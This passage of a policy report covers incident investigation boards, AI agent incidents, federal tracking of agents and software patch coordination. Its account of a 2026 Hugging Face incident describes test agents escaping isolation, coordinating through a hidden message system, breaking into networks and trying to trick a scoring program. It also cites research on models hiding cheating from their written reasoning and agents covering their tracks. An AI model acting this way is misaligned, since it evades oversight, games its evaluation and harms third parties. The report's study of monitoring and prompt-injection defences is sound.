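| A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Replace keys often and automatically, and store them in isolated systems | By September 2024, it was replacing keys automatically and storing them in dedicated security hardware |
| Different programs checked logins in different ways, and some accepted the wrong kind of key | Use the same checking software everywhere | It fixed the specific flaw by early July 2023; shared software checked 73% of logins to its own applications by September 2024 and 90% by April 2025 |
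| The State Department caught the intrusion with a log that only premium customers received | Give every customer access logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months | It made more logs free and doubled the standard retention period to 180 days |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to show how the key was stolen | Keep logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards | It set a two-year minimum for security logs from its login systems |
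| Managers gave security too low a priority | The chief executive and directors should publish a plan with dates and hold senior managers to it | It tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals |

This record looks good, but the board was not responsible for all of it. Microsoft repaired the specific flaw before the review began and announced the free logs in July 2023, under pressure from CISA. The review probably helped most with the slower, more expensive work, which a company can easily postpone once the news coverage ends.

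The figures also come from Microsoft itself. The board wanted CISA to check with the major cloud providers every year which of the board's recommended protections they were using, and to publish their answers, including any refusal to answer. CISA does not appear to have published any results. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported "significant effort by Microsoft" to replace ageing technology. Joyce sat on the board and so was well informed, but was writing only days after the report came out.

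Later events suggest that Microsoft's repairs were real but incomplete. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found another flaw in how Microsoft checked logins. It could have let an attacker into almost any organization's account with Microsoft's cloud identity service. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and said it had found no sign of abuse. The flaw involved an old service that the company was already retiring, so its improvements had evidently not reached all of its older systems.

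### When an AI agent caused the incident

If an ordinary program fails, investigators can usually find the faulty lines of code. Nobody writes an AI agent's behavior line by line. It comes from training, from the instructions the agent receives and from whatever it encounters while it works. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into three groups:

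- System factors stay the same from one job to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

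Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden command and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The agent's mistake is the cognitive error, the page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such commands is a system factor. The user's employer could block the page, but only the developer could add a filter for all users.

The scheme borrows from aviation, where investigators use a four-level system that runs from a pilot's unsafe act up to the airline's management. None of the three groups for AI agents is reserved for managers' decisions, so a board should add that level back. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends keeping the records the board would need, including who approved a system, what safeguards they had documented and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem.

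The technical evidence also differs from that of an ordinary outage. Investigators need the exact version of the model, because developers change models often. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI was unsure why, but suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful in combination. Testing that explanation would require the old and new versions and a list of the changes.

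An AI system's instructions are just as important to finding the cause. In May 2025 somebody changed the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began raising a political claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations. Investigators can use a list of an AI agent's tools and permissions to work out what it could have done, then check the action log for what it did.

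Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which can reveal a plan that their actions alone would not. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Investigators should compare the written reasoning with the actions, and find out whether the developer's training could have made that reasoning less accurate.

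Even with all this evidence, investigators may not be able to reproduce the behavior, because the same model can respond differently to the same task. A few reruns without the behavior prove very little, so investigators have to measure how often it happens. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it even once. A 95 percent chance would take about 3,000 runs.

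Most of these materials belong to the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears. Retraining would be the closest thing to a proper test of a cause in training, but it would be very expensive for a large model.

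Such incidents are not rare. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 cases in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by covering their tracks.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far. The company was testing how well several models could break into software, in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet. Agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another on a shared internal system, and broke into parts of OpenAI's network as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

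OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the warnings to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message system and noticed forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the response did not know that the message system existed or that it mattered. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the message system, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. The team had fixed the outage without finding out why the agents caused it.

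Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI wrote to the company the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, and it said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face, one of several groups that investigated, examined its own systems and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyze the attack, and The Record reports that the company switched to a model it could run itself. A federal board would need to arrange access to suitable models before an incident.

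OpenAI conducted the main investigation with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research separately studied the agents' behavior, using roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

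Outside researchers corrected the motive given in the first reports, which said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says agents had found a way to produce an answer for any task within four hours. They spent the following days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting those answers, and METR and Redwood told Forlini that this was the main reason for the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message system joined in.

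The correction changes the remedy, because the agents already had the answers. OpenAI has to deal with a model that keeps working on a task by any available means. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had been after them. OpenAI also found that the agents' effort was pointless, because the company's version of the scoring program never made the check they were trying to defeat.

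Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message system. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that difficulty caused the misconduct, because agents that solve a task quickly have less time to misbehave. But it fits OpenAI's finding that agents took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

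OpenAI also tested its failed safeguards. The test environment lacked the protections of its public products. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The second result calls for some caution because OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognize this type of behavior while reviewing the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the result shows that it can detect a type of attack it was tuned to recognize, but is weaker evidence that it would detect a new one. An outside investigator could test the monitor as it stood in early July.

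OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's outside study to July 7 through July 13, which excluded the missed warning in May, the flawed response to the outage on July 4, and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. METR and Redwood could therefore explain the agents' conduct far better than OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs, but no independent party has published an account of who knew what or who approved the restart. Forlini adds that the company did not disclose the instructions it gave the agents.

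OpenAI has since made substantial changes. It now monitors the reasoning of all its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and alerts for the most serious behavior go directly to security staff. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. An inspector could easily check most of these measures, but no federal body is responsible for doing so.

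### Keeping track of recommendations

Investigators can usually only recommend changes, so they need to track what happens to their advice. The NTSB, which cannot enforce its recommendations, does this well. It addresses each one to a specific agency, company or association and asks for a reply within 90 days, a deadline that the Secretary of Transportation must meet by law. Staff judge whether the response is acceptable and keep the recommendation open until the recipient acts or the NTSB gives up. Anyone can look up the correspondence.

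The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long reported that recipients adopt over 80 percent of them. That is impressive for an agency that cannot require anyone to adopt them. The adoption rate does not measure how much danger has been removed, because a new warning label and a redesigned wing each count once. The rate can also rise if investigators avoid recommending changes that they expect recipients to refuse.

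Some of the most important recommendations take the longest to carry out. After two trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic systems to stop trains whose drivers miss a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, and railroads finished installing them only in December 2020. In the meantime, more than 300 people died in accidents that the NTSB says the systems could have prevented. The NTSB's persistence mattered, since few other organizations would have pursued the same recommendation for 50 years.

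Nobody is tracking whether the Cyber Safety Review Board's 54 recommendations are carried out. In his written testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Herr asked Congress to require the board to track its advice systematically. He found that it was already hard to measure how much of the board's advice companies had followed. For example, the government had paid more attention to free software since the Log4j report, but the Log4j flaw itself may have been the reason.

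The clearest success came from the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Lapsus$. When the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against phone number takeovers in late 2023, its chairwoman said the commission was acting on the board's recommendation. But the commission had first proposed such rules in 2021, before the board existed, and it later postponed the deadline for telephone companies to comply.

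Recommendations can be tracked only if they are specific. The Microsoft report recommends that cloud providers keep customers' access logs for six months by default, and anyone with an account can check whether they do. It also recommends that providers "take accountability for the security outcomes of their customers," but no evidence could settle whether they have. A new board could require each recommendation to name who should act, what they should do, by when, and what would count as proof.

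### Whether reviews prevent repeats

Aviation provides the most encouraging evidence. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, almost 16 years passed before another US airliner crashed with heavy loss of life. Pilots' training also draws on decades of investigations. Wheeler, a student pilot, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that she once took off alone with her wing flaps wrongly set, and credited NTSB investigations with giving her the training to survive. But aircraft, navigation and regulation all improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the gain in safety is due to investigations.

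Software has no comparable record, and three reports are too few to show an effect. The best evidence may be a comparison in the Microsoft report. In 2009 Chinese hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google then redesigned its login system to keep a record, wherever possible, of every credential it issues, so that it can recognize forgeries. Microsoft did not make an equivalent change, and 14 years later a group that researchers have linked to the 2009 attacks broke in with forged credentials. This suggests that learning from an incident can prevent a repeat, and that companies often fail to learn from one another's incidents unless somebody makes them. But this is only one comparison, and Google had the stronger motive because it had been a victim.

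Investigations can fail when they become a search for someone to blame. Blame discourages staff from talking, as Homendy feared would happen at Boeing, and firing an engineer doesn't change the conditions the next one will work in. The board's Microsoft report was severe, but it criticized the company's decisions and leadership rather than individual engineers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the report a "well-earned rebuke" and says the board gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

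Reports can also come too late. The Microsoft review took a little over seven months from its announcement. At that pace, a federal investigation that began when OpenAI admitted its role in July 2026 would finish around the end of February 2027. OpenAI was already preparing a more capable model, Astra, when it published its own findings in August. The NTSB usually publishes the basic facts of a crash within about 30 days, and it can issue urgent recommendations long before it determines the cause. METR likewise suggests investigating AI incidents briefly at first, then in more depth, which could take months.

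Sometimes the warning exists and nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's own data contained more than 15,000 cases since late 2021 in which helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near that airport. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies have no equivalent of aviation's shared system for collecting near misses. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. A board that relied on companies' automatic monitors would miss many of those cases, so it should also take reports directly from employees, customers and outside researchers.

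## Keeping track of AI agents in federal agencies

If an AI agent in a federal agency caused an incident, investigators would need to know which agent it was, who was responsible for it and what it had done. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it was running the test they were taking. An agency that buys agents from several vendors would probably know less. The Office of Rep. Gottheimer says most organizations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorized agents are running in their systems. It gives no figures, but audits of the government's own AI lists suggest the problem is real.

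### What lawmakers have proposed

DiMolfetta describes the November proposal as "safeguards for federal AI agents." The description doesn't specify what agencies would have to install, who would check compliance, or what would happen to agencies that didn't comply. Until the text is available, Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act is the best guide to what such safeguards might involve.

The act would have NIST write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, monitoring what they do, and allowing, denying or revoking their access. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would also cover tests of agents' security and reliability. Nair (2026) calls the act the first federal bill to mandate specific NIST security standards for agents.

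The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but Gottheimer's office says the bill requires federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. This requirement is stronger than the pressure on bidders for new contracts that Axios describes. If it applies only to new contracts, agents bought under earlier contracts could remain exempt until those contracts end.

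NIST would have one year to write the standards, so a bill signed on July 1, 2027 would produce them by July 2028, and officials would still have to write them into purchasing rules. That is slow for this technology. PYMNTS quotes one critic's complaint that NIST has answered the arrival of agents with "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening." (An RFI is a request for information from the public.) But NIST already has work to build on. It published a draft paper on agents' identities in February 2026 and is adapting its main catalogue of security controls for AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

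Federal agencies already have some advice, though none of it is binding. On May 1, CISA (2026), the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued a guide to AI agents. In its summary of the guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

A rival bill from Warner would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet companies that supply AI agents. This could mean that agencies don't each have to investigate the same vendor, but a vetted vendor's agent can still do damage if an agency gives it too much access.

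### Listing every agent

An invented example shows what the four jobs involve. Suppose a federal benefits office has an agent, Letters-1, that writes to 2,000 claimants a day. It reads a claimant's file, drafts a letter and, if the matter is routine, sends it. The office's inventory might contain this entry:

| Item | Entry for Letters-1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Responsible official | Head of correspondence |
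| Supplier and version | Vendor's name, model version, date of last change |
| May read | One case file at a time, as the case system assigns it |
| May send without approval | Address confirmations and payment notices |
| Needs a person's approval | Any letter that refuses, cuts or stops a benefit |
| May not | Change payments, open unassigned files, email outsiders |
| Permission ends | September 30, unless the official renews it |

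The Stop Rogue AI Act calls for a "continuous" and "machine-readable" inventory. Other software could then compare the inventory with what is running, and the office's login system could block any agent not listed.

To keep the list complete, the office would have to search for agents. It could look for accounts that act faster than a person could, network traffic to AI companies, and software purchases. Each search would miss some agents. An agent that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud, for example, might never appear in the office's own network traffic.

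Current rules require much less. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires most agencies to list their uses of AI once a year. FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reports that each entry covers details such as the stage of development, whether the agency built or bought the system, and whether it involves personal data. If an office switches on an agent just after the annual count, the agent could run for almost a year before it appears on the list. CISA already requires civilian agencies to scan their networks for devices every seven days, so a faster schedule is possible. But those scans find computers, and one computer can run many agents.

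The latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The number of agents cannot be worked out from this total, because "drafting letters" would count as one use whether the office ran one agent or 500, and many listed uses, such as software that sorts images, involve no agents. Some of the growth may come from better reporting.

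Auditors have found mistakes even in these simpler lists. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. It told 15 of them to add missing information and make their data follow the government's instructions. Agencies may have improved since then, but a continuous list of agents would be much harder to maintain than an annual list of uses.

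The office would know its inventory had failed if it found an unlisted agent or an entry whose responsible official had left. It might also learn of a failure from a claimant who called about a letter that no listed system had sent.

### Verifying who built and runs it

A name on a list does not prove that the program asking for a case file is really Letters-1. NIST's February draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), looks at how existing identity standards could provide that proof. For Letters-1, the process might work like this:

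1. When the agent starts, the office's systems give it a cryptographic identity that other software can check. One candidate standard for this is called SPIFFE.
2. The agent uses that identity to request a token, a temporary digital pass that states what it may do and on whose behalf. OAuth, a standard that many websites already use, sets out how to issue such passes.
3. The case system checks the token before it opens a file.
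4. When the office retires the agent, another standard, SCIM, lets it remove the agent's identity from all connected systems.

The token should identify both the agent and the official it works for, so that someone is accountable for the agent's actions and its work isn't mistaken for the official's own.

A valid identity shows that a request came from Letters-1, but the agent could still be unsafe, because the identity doesn't show whether the vendor trained the model well or changed it last week. Gottheimer's office wants agencies to have proof of who built an agent, "not just a vendor's word." A digital signature can prove that a particular company released a particular version, but an agency would still have to take the company's word for most of what happened during training.

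The May guide recommends giving each agent its own identity and checking that identity repeatedly while the agent works, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The easy alternative is to let an agent use an employee's login. If Letters-1 used a clerk's account, the records would show the clerk sending 2,000 letters a day, and the agent could open every file the clerk could.

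Several US banks already have a version of this problem and say they cannot tell whether an agent in an account is rogue or working for the customer (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). NIST's project would not help much at first, because it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The benefits office would therefore need another way to handle a claimant's personal AI assistant, or an impostor's agent posing as one.

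### Recording and watching what it does

Agents are especially vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material they read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Letters-1 is exposed to the same risk because it reads documents that strangers upload.

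Suppose somebody uploads a PDF with hidden text that tells the agent to collect other people's files and email them to an outside address. The log might look like this:

| Time | Action (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Letters-1 opens case 4417 | Allowed; the case system assigned it |
| 10:02:14 | Reads a PDF from the claimant | Allowed; log marks it as outside material |
| 10:02:19 | Tries to open cases 4418 to 4467 | Refused; not assigned |
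| 10:02:20 | Tries to email an outside address | Refused; system alerts security staff |
| 10:06:00 | Security officer suspends Letters-1 | System cancels its tokens |
| 10:06:40 | Tries to send a payment notice | Refused; agent suspended |

The permissions stopped the theft of 50 files before anyone noticed it. If the agent had used the clerk's login, the case system would have opened all of them. The log then helps staff clean up. At 2,000 letters in an eight-hour day, the agent sends about four a minute, so it could have sent around 15 between the alert and the suspension. Staff should check those letters because the agent was already following a stranger's instructions.

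The log is useful only if the agent cannot alter it. The office should store it on a separate system where Letters-1 can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that any later change is easy to detect because the codes no longer match. Booth and colleagues want agents to log their intent as well as their actions, though stated intent can be as unreliable as an agent's written reasoning.

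Monitoring creates work for staff. If Letters-1 takes six logged steps for each letter, it produces 12,000 entries a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would raise 120 false alarms a day, which would take staff 20 hours to check at ten minutes each. An office would probably start ignoring a monitor like that. Wrongly flagging only one entry in 1,000 would cut the checking to two hours.

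Federal rules on keeping these records overlap but are not entirely consistent. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on August 21, explains how agencies should decide whether an AI system's inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. If they are, agencies may destroy them only on a schedule the Archives has approved. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that using AI does not by itself create a federal record and that there is no "one size fits all" approach. The letter a claimant receives would almost certainly count as a federal record. It is less clear whether the refused attempt to open case 4418 would count, though an investigator would want it more than the letter.

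A 2021 OMB memo fills part of the gap by requiring agencies to keep most security logs for 30 months. However, it predates today's agents and was written for records such as logins and network traffic, not the instructions an agent receives. Agencies have also struggled to comply. GAO found in a separate 2023 review that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed the deadline for the memo's most advanced requirements.

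Monitoring has failed if claimants report a problem before the office's own alerts flag it, or if the log has a gap at the time of an incident. The office can test its monitoring by planting a harmless hidden instruction in a practice file and timing how long staff take to notice it.

### Changing or withdrawing its access

The simplest way to control an agent is to give it few permissions. Letters-1 doesn't need to change payments, so it should have no access to the payment system. Booth and colleagues ask how an agency can apply this principle when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. An agency can start by letting an agent only draft letters, then allow it to send routine ones after some months of good results. A general office assistant is harder to restrict because its job is to do whatever an employee asks.

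Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately, because many systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been cancelled. If the tokens for Letters-1 last an hour, it could send up to 250 more letters after a security officer suspends it. With five-minute tokens, it could send about 21. The log above is based on a stricter design in which every system checks for cancellation before each action. That is safer, but if the checking service fails, all the office's agents stop.

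The officer also has to deal with whatever the agent left behind. Letters may be waiting at the printer, another copy of the agent may be running, and the vendor may hold a separate password to the case system. Holding outgoing letters for two hours would give staff a chance to withdraw them.

Stopping the agent can itself do harm, because a claimant who does not hear about a refusal may miss the deadline to appeal. The office therefore needs people who can take over the urgent letters, and it should practice the handover.

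OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from April 2025, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight, and stop using any that do not comply. Software that decides who gets benefits would normally qualify. Letters-1 might not qualify if employees make the decisions and the agent only explains them. But a letter that gives the wrong appeal deadline can also cause someone to lose their benefits, so the office would be wise to follow the stricter rules anyway.

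A revocation has failed if the log shows the agent doing anything after it was suspended. Agencies can test for this in drills, and Congress could ask them to report the results.

### Who would do the work

Cost is the strongest practical objection, and staff time is probably the largest part of it. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

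At the benefits office, for example, if an employee spent three minutes checking each of the 2,000 letters sent a day, the checks would take 100 hours, or the full time of more than 12 people, and the agent would save very little. If only one letter in ten refuses, cuts or stops a benefit, checking just those would take ten hours a day, which two people could manage. The other 1,800 letters would go out unread, so the office would have to rely on narrow permissions for the agent, good logs and perhaps a small random sample.

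This is a reason to choose carefully where people intervene, and it makes the other controls more important. An agency that can afford neither reviewers nor working logs should not let an agent send letters. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive some of the rules for high-impact systems, but the agency must report these waivers. A rise in waivers justified by staff shortages would be an early warning that agencies are adopting agents faster than they can supervise them.

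### Agents inside bought software

An agency may acquire an agent without deciding to. Suppose the benefits office has used the same word processor for years, and an update adds an assistant that can read shared folders and send messages. Staff don't add the assistant to the inventory because they never bought an agent.

OMB's reporting system could hide the change when an AI product gains the ability to take actions. Agencies can report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form instead of describing each use separately, which saves a lot of needless paperwork when thousands of employees use the same chatbot. But a product can stay under the same heading after it gains that ability, which is when the agency most needs to review it again.

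Scanning will not fully solve this, because the agent may run on the vendor's computers under the product's ordinary name. A better remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before adding an agent, leave it off by default, supply its logs and let the agency disable it without losing the rest of the product. OMB's 2025 memo on buying AI already encourages agencies to consider requiring vendors to disclose AI even in contracts that weren't expected to involve it. The Stop Rogue AI Act could turn such advice into a standard condition of sale. That may be its most useful effect, because a small agency on its own has little chance of getting these terms from a large software company.

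### Backers with something to sell

Three of the five supporters that Gottheimer's office lists have a commercial interest in the subject. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, Infoblox sells tools for managing and protecting networks, and GoDaddy sells internet domain names. The other two, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, are advocacy groups.

Infoblox praised the bill for promoting discovery standards that build on the domain name system, the internet's address book. That system is central to Infoblox's business and GoDaddy's. Palo Alto Networks called the bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act" in its statement, apparently using an earlier title, so the company may have seen a draft. Companies commonly see drafts in Washington, and that doesn't make the bill a bad one. Network security companies are also well placed to know how poorly their customers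 keep track of agents.

The standards could end up describing the backers' products. Agencies could then spend their money on software that finds AI agents and have too few people to act on what it finds. Infoblox itself argues for open standards that do not tie agencies to one company, and the standards Booth and colleagues are considering are open. NIST could hold the companies to this by building a working example with free software before it finishes the standards. If the example could meet a requirement only by using a particular company's product, NIST would know the requirement was too narrow.

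## Coordinating software fixes between CISA and technology providers

The remaining idea in the November coverage is the vaguest. DiMolfetta describes it only as "stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers." The providers are presumably the companies whose operating systems, cloud services and security products other organizations use. It is unclear whether they would have new duties or CISA would just invite them to work with it more often.

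They already have several ways to work together, nearly all voluntary for the companies:

- **Joint planning.** CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 so that its staff and companies could prepare for attacks and share what they see. In January 2025 the group published a playbook for sharing information about AI security.
- **Private reporting.** A researcher who finds a flaw can report it to CISA, which contacts the vendor and arranges a publication date. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish after 45 days.
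- **Common names.** CISA pays for the CVE program, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.
- **Warnings of attacks.** CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

None of these channels gives CISA a say in how a company tests or releases an update. Scientific American's *Massive CrowdStrike Tech Outage Highlights Global Vulnerabilities* explains that companies such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Apple have direct access to their customers' computers, so customers have to trust that the updates work. Better coordination would have to help close security holes quickly without causing outages.

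### From a flaw to a working fix

Repairing a flaw takes five steps, and a delay at any of them leaves the software open to attack:

1. A researcher or an AI system finds the flaw and works out whether an attacker could use it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the developers, who confirm it and check whether somebody else has already reported it.
3. The developers write a fix. If they hurry, they may block only one way of exploiting the flaw or break another feature.
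4. They test the fix on the kinds of equipment their customers use.
5. They release it, and each customer decides how much more testing to do before installing it.

Once a vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw and exploit it before customers install the fix. A customer who spends a week testing the fix is exposed for that week, but installing it immediately risks taking down the customer's own systems.

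The best delay before installing an update depends on what attackers are doing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $10 million and an outage $2 million. Installing the update untested carries a 2 percent chance of an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. The table shows the expected cost of an outage plus the expected cost of a break-in during testing.

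| Days of testing | Break-in risk of 1 in 20,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 a day | 1 in 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $20,500 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| 2 | $11,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| 6 | $3,600 | $60,600 | $600,600 |

If few attackers are interested in the flaw, the company should test for about six days. If many are using it, even one day of testing triples the expected cost. Real companies don't know these numbers, but CISA can often tell them whether attacks have begun, which helps them decide how long to test.

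### The flood of reports

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, or over 300 a day, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). That is more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

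Many of the flaws had been there for years, so these figures do not mean that software suddenly got worse. Finding the flaws is good news if developers can repair them before attackers find them.

So far, fixes lag far behind reports of flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covers a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of such flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had a fix. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to act on. But "fixed" means only that the developers have written a repair, and customers may not have installed it.

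Volunteers who maintain free software do much of this work. An AI system can produce a report in minutes, but a maintainer who knows the code still has to judge whether the problem is real and a proposed fix is safe. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the House's June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CISA give grants to US-based developers of critical open-source software for patching and maintenance. AI companies would have to give those developers access to models that can find and fix flaws. Both measures would help, but the grants are probably more important because better tools for finding flaws also produce more reports to check.

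### Fixing the most dangerous flaws first

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck. The firm sells data on exploited flaws, so it has a commercial interest in ranking flaws by whether attackers exploit them, but the case for doing so is strong.

Suppose a hospital's software contains 2,000 of this year's flaws and its staff can fix 20 a day. At the average rate, attackers will exploit 28 of them. If the staff work in random order, they will fix 200 flaws in ten days, including about three of the 28. If they knew which 28 to fix first, they could fix them all in two days. A realistic ranking would fall in between. If its top 200 included 21 of the 28, then in ten days the staff could fix three-quarters of the flaws that attackers will exploit.

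CISA's catalogue supports this approach. The 2021 directive that created it gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws. But a flaw usually gets onto the list only after someone has noticed an attack that used it. Hospitals and utilities also need predictions about which flaws attackers will use next. These predictions depend on details such as how easy a flaw is to exploit and whether an attacker can reach it over the internet.

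That information is becoming harder to get from the government. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that NIST now provides such context for only some flaws. He blamed lower staffing and funding.

Even if the share stays at 1.4 percent, attackers will be using twice as many flaws if the total doubles. The share could also rise as AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

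### Releasing fixes in stages

A vendor can reduce the risk of an outage by sending an update to a few machines first. It might start with 1 percent of machines, check for crashes, then move to 10 percent, 50 percent and all of them. If something goes wrong, it stops and restores the previous version (a rollback).

A staged release could have limited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. The company sent a defective update to its customers' Windows computers all at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had received it. Those that had already crashed could not start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the machines first and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 would have failed. The company has since adopted staged releases for updates of this type and given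 customers more control over when they receive them.

Releasing the July fix in stages would probably not have prevented Microsoft's outage in November 2026. The fix caused no visible harm for about four months, so each stage would have looked healthy unless engineers had also tested it under extreme load. After four months, a fix is harder to roll back too, because later updates may depend on it.

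When a vendor releases a security fix in stages, attackers can start studying it once the first 1 percent of machines receive it, while the other 99 percent are still exposed. If attacks are under way, the vendor can shorten the stages and begin with machines that are reachable from the internet. Customers who cannot install a fix yet can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature or block outside access to it.

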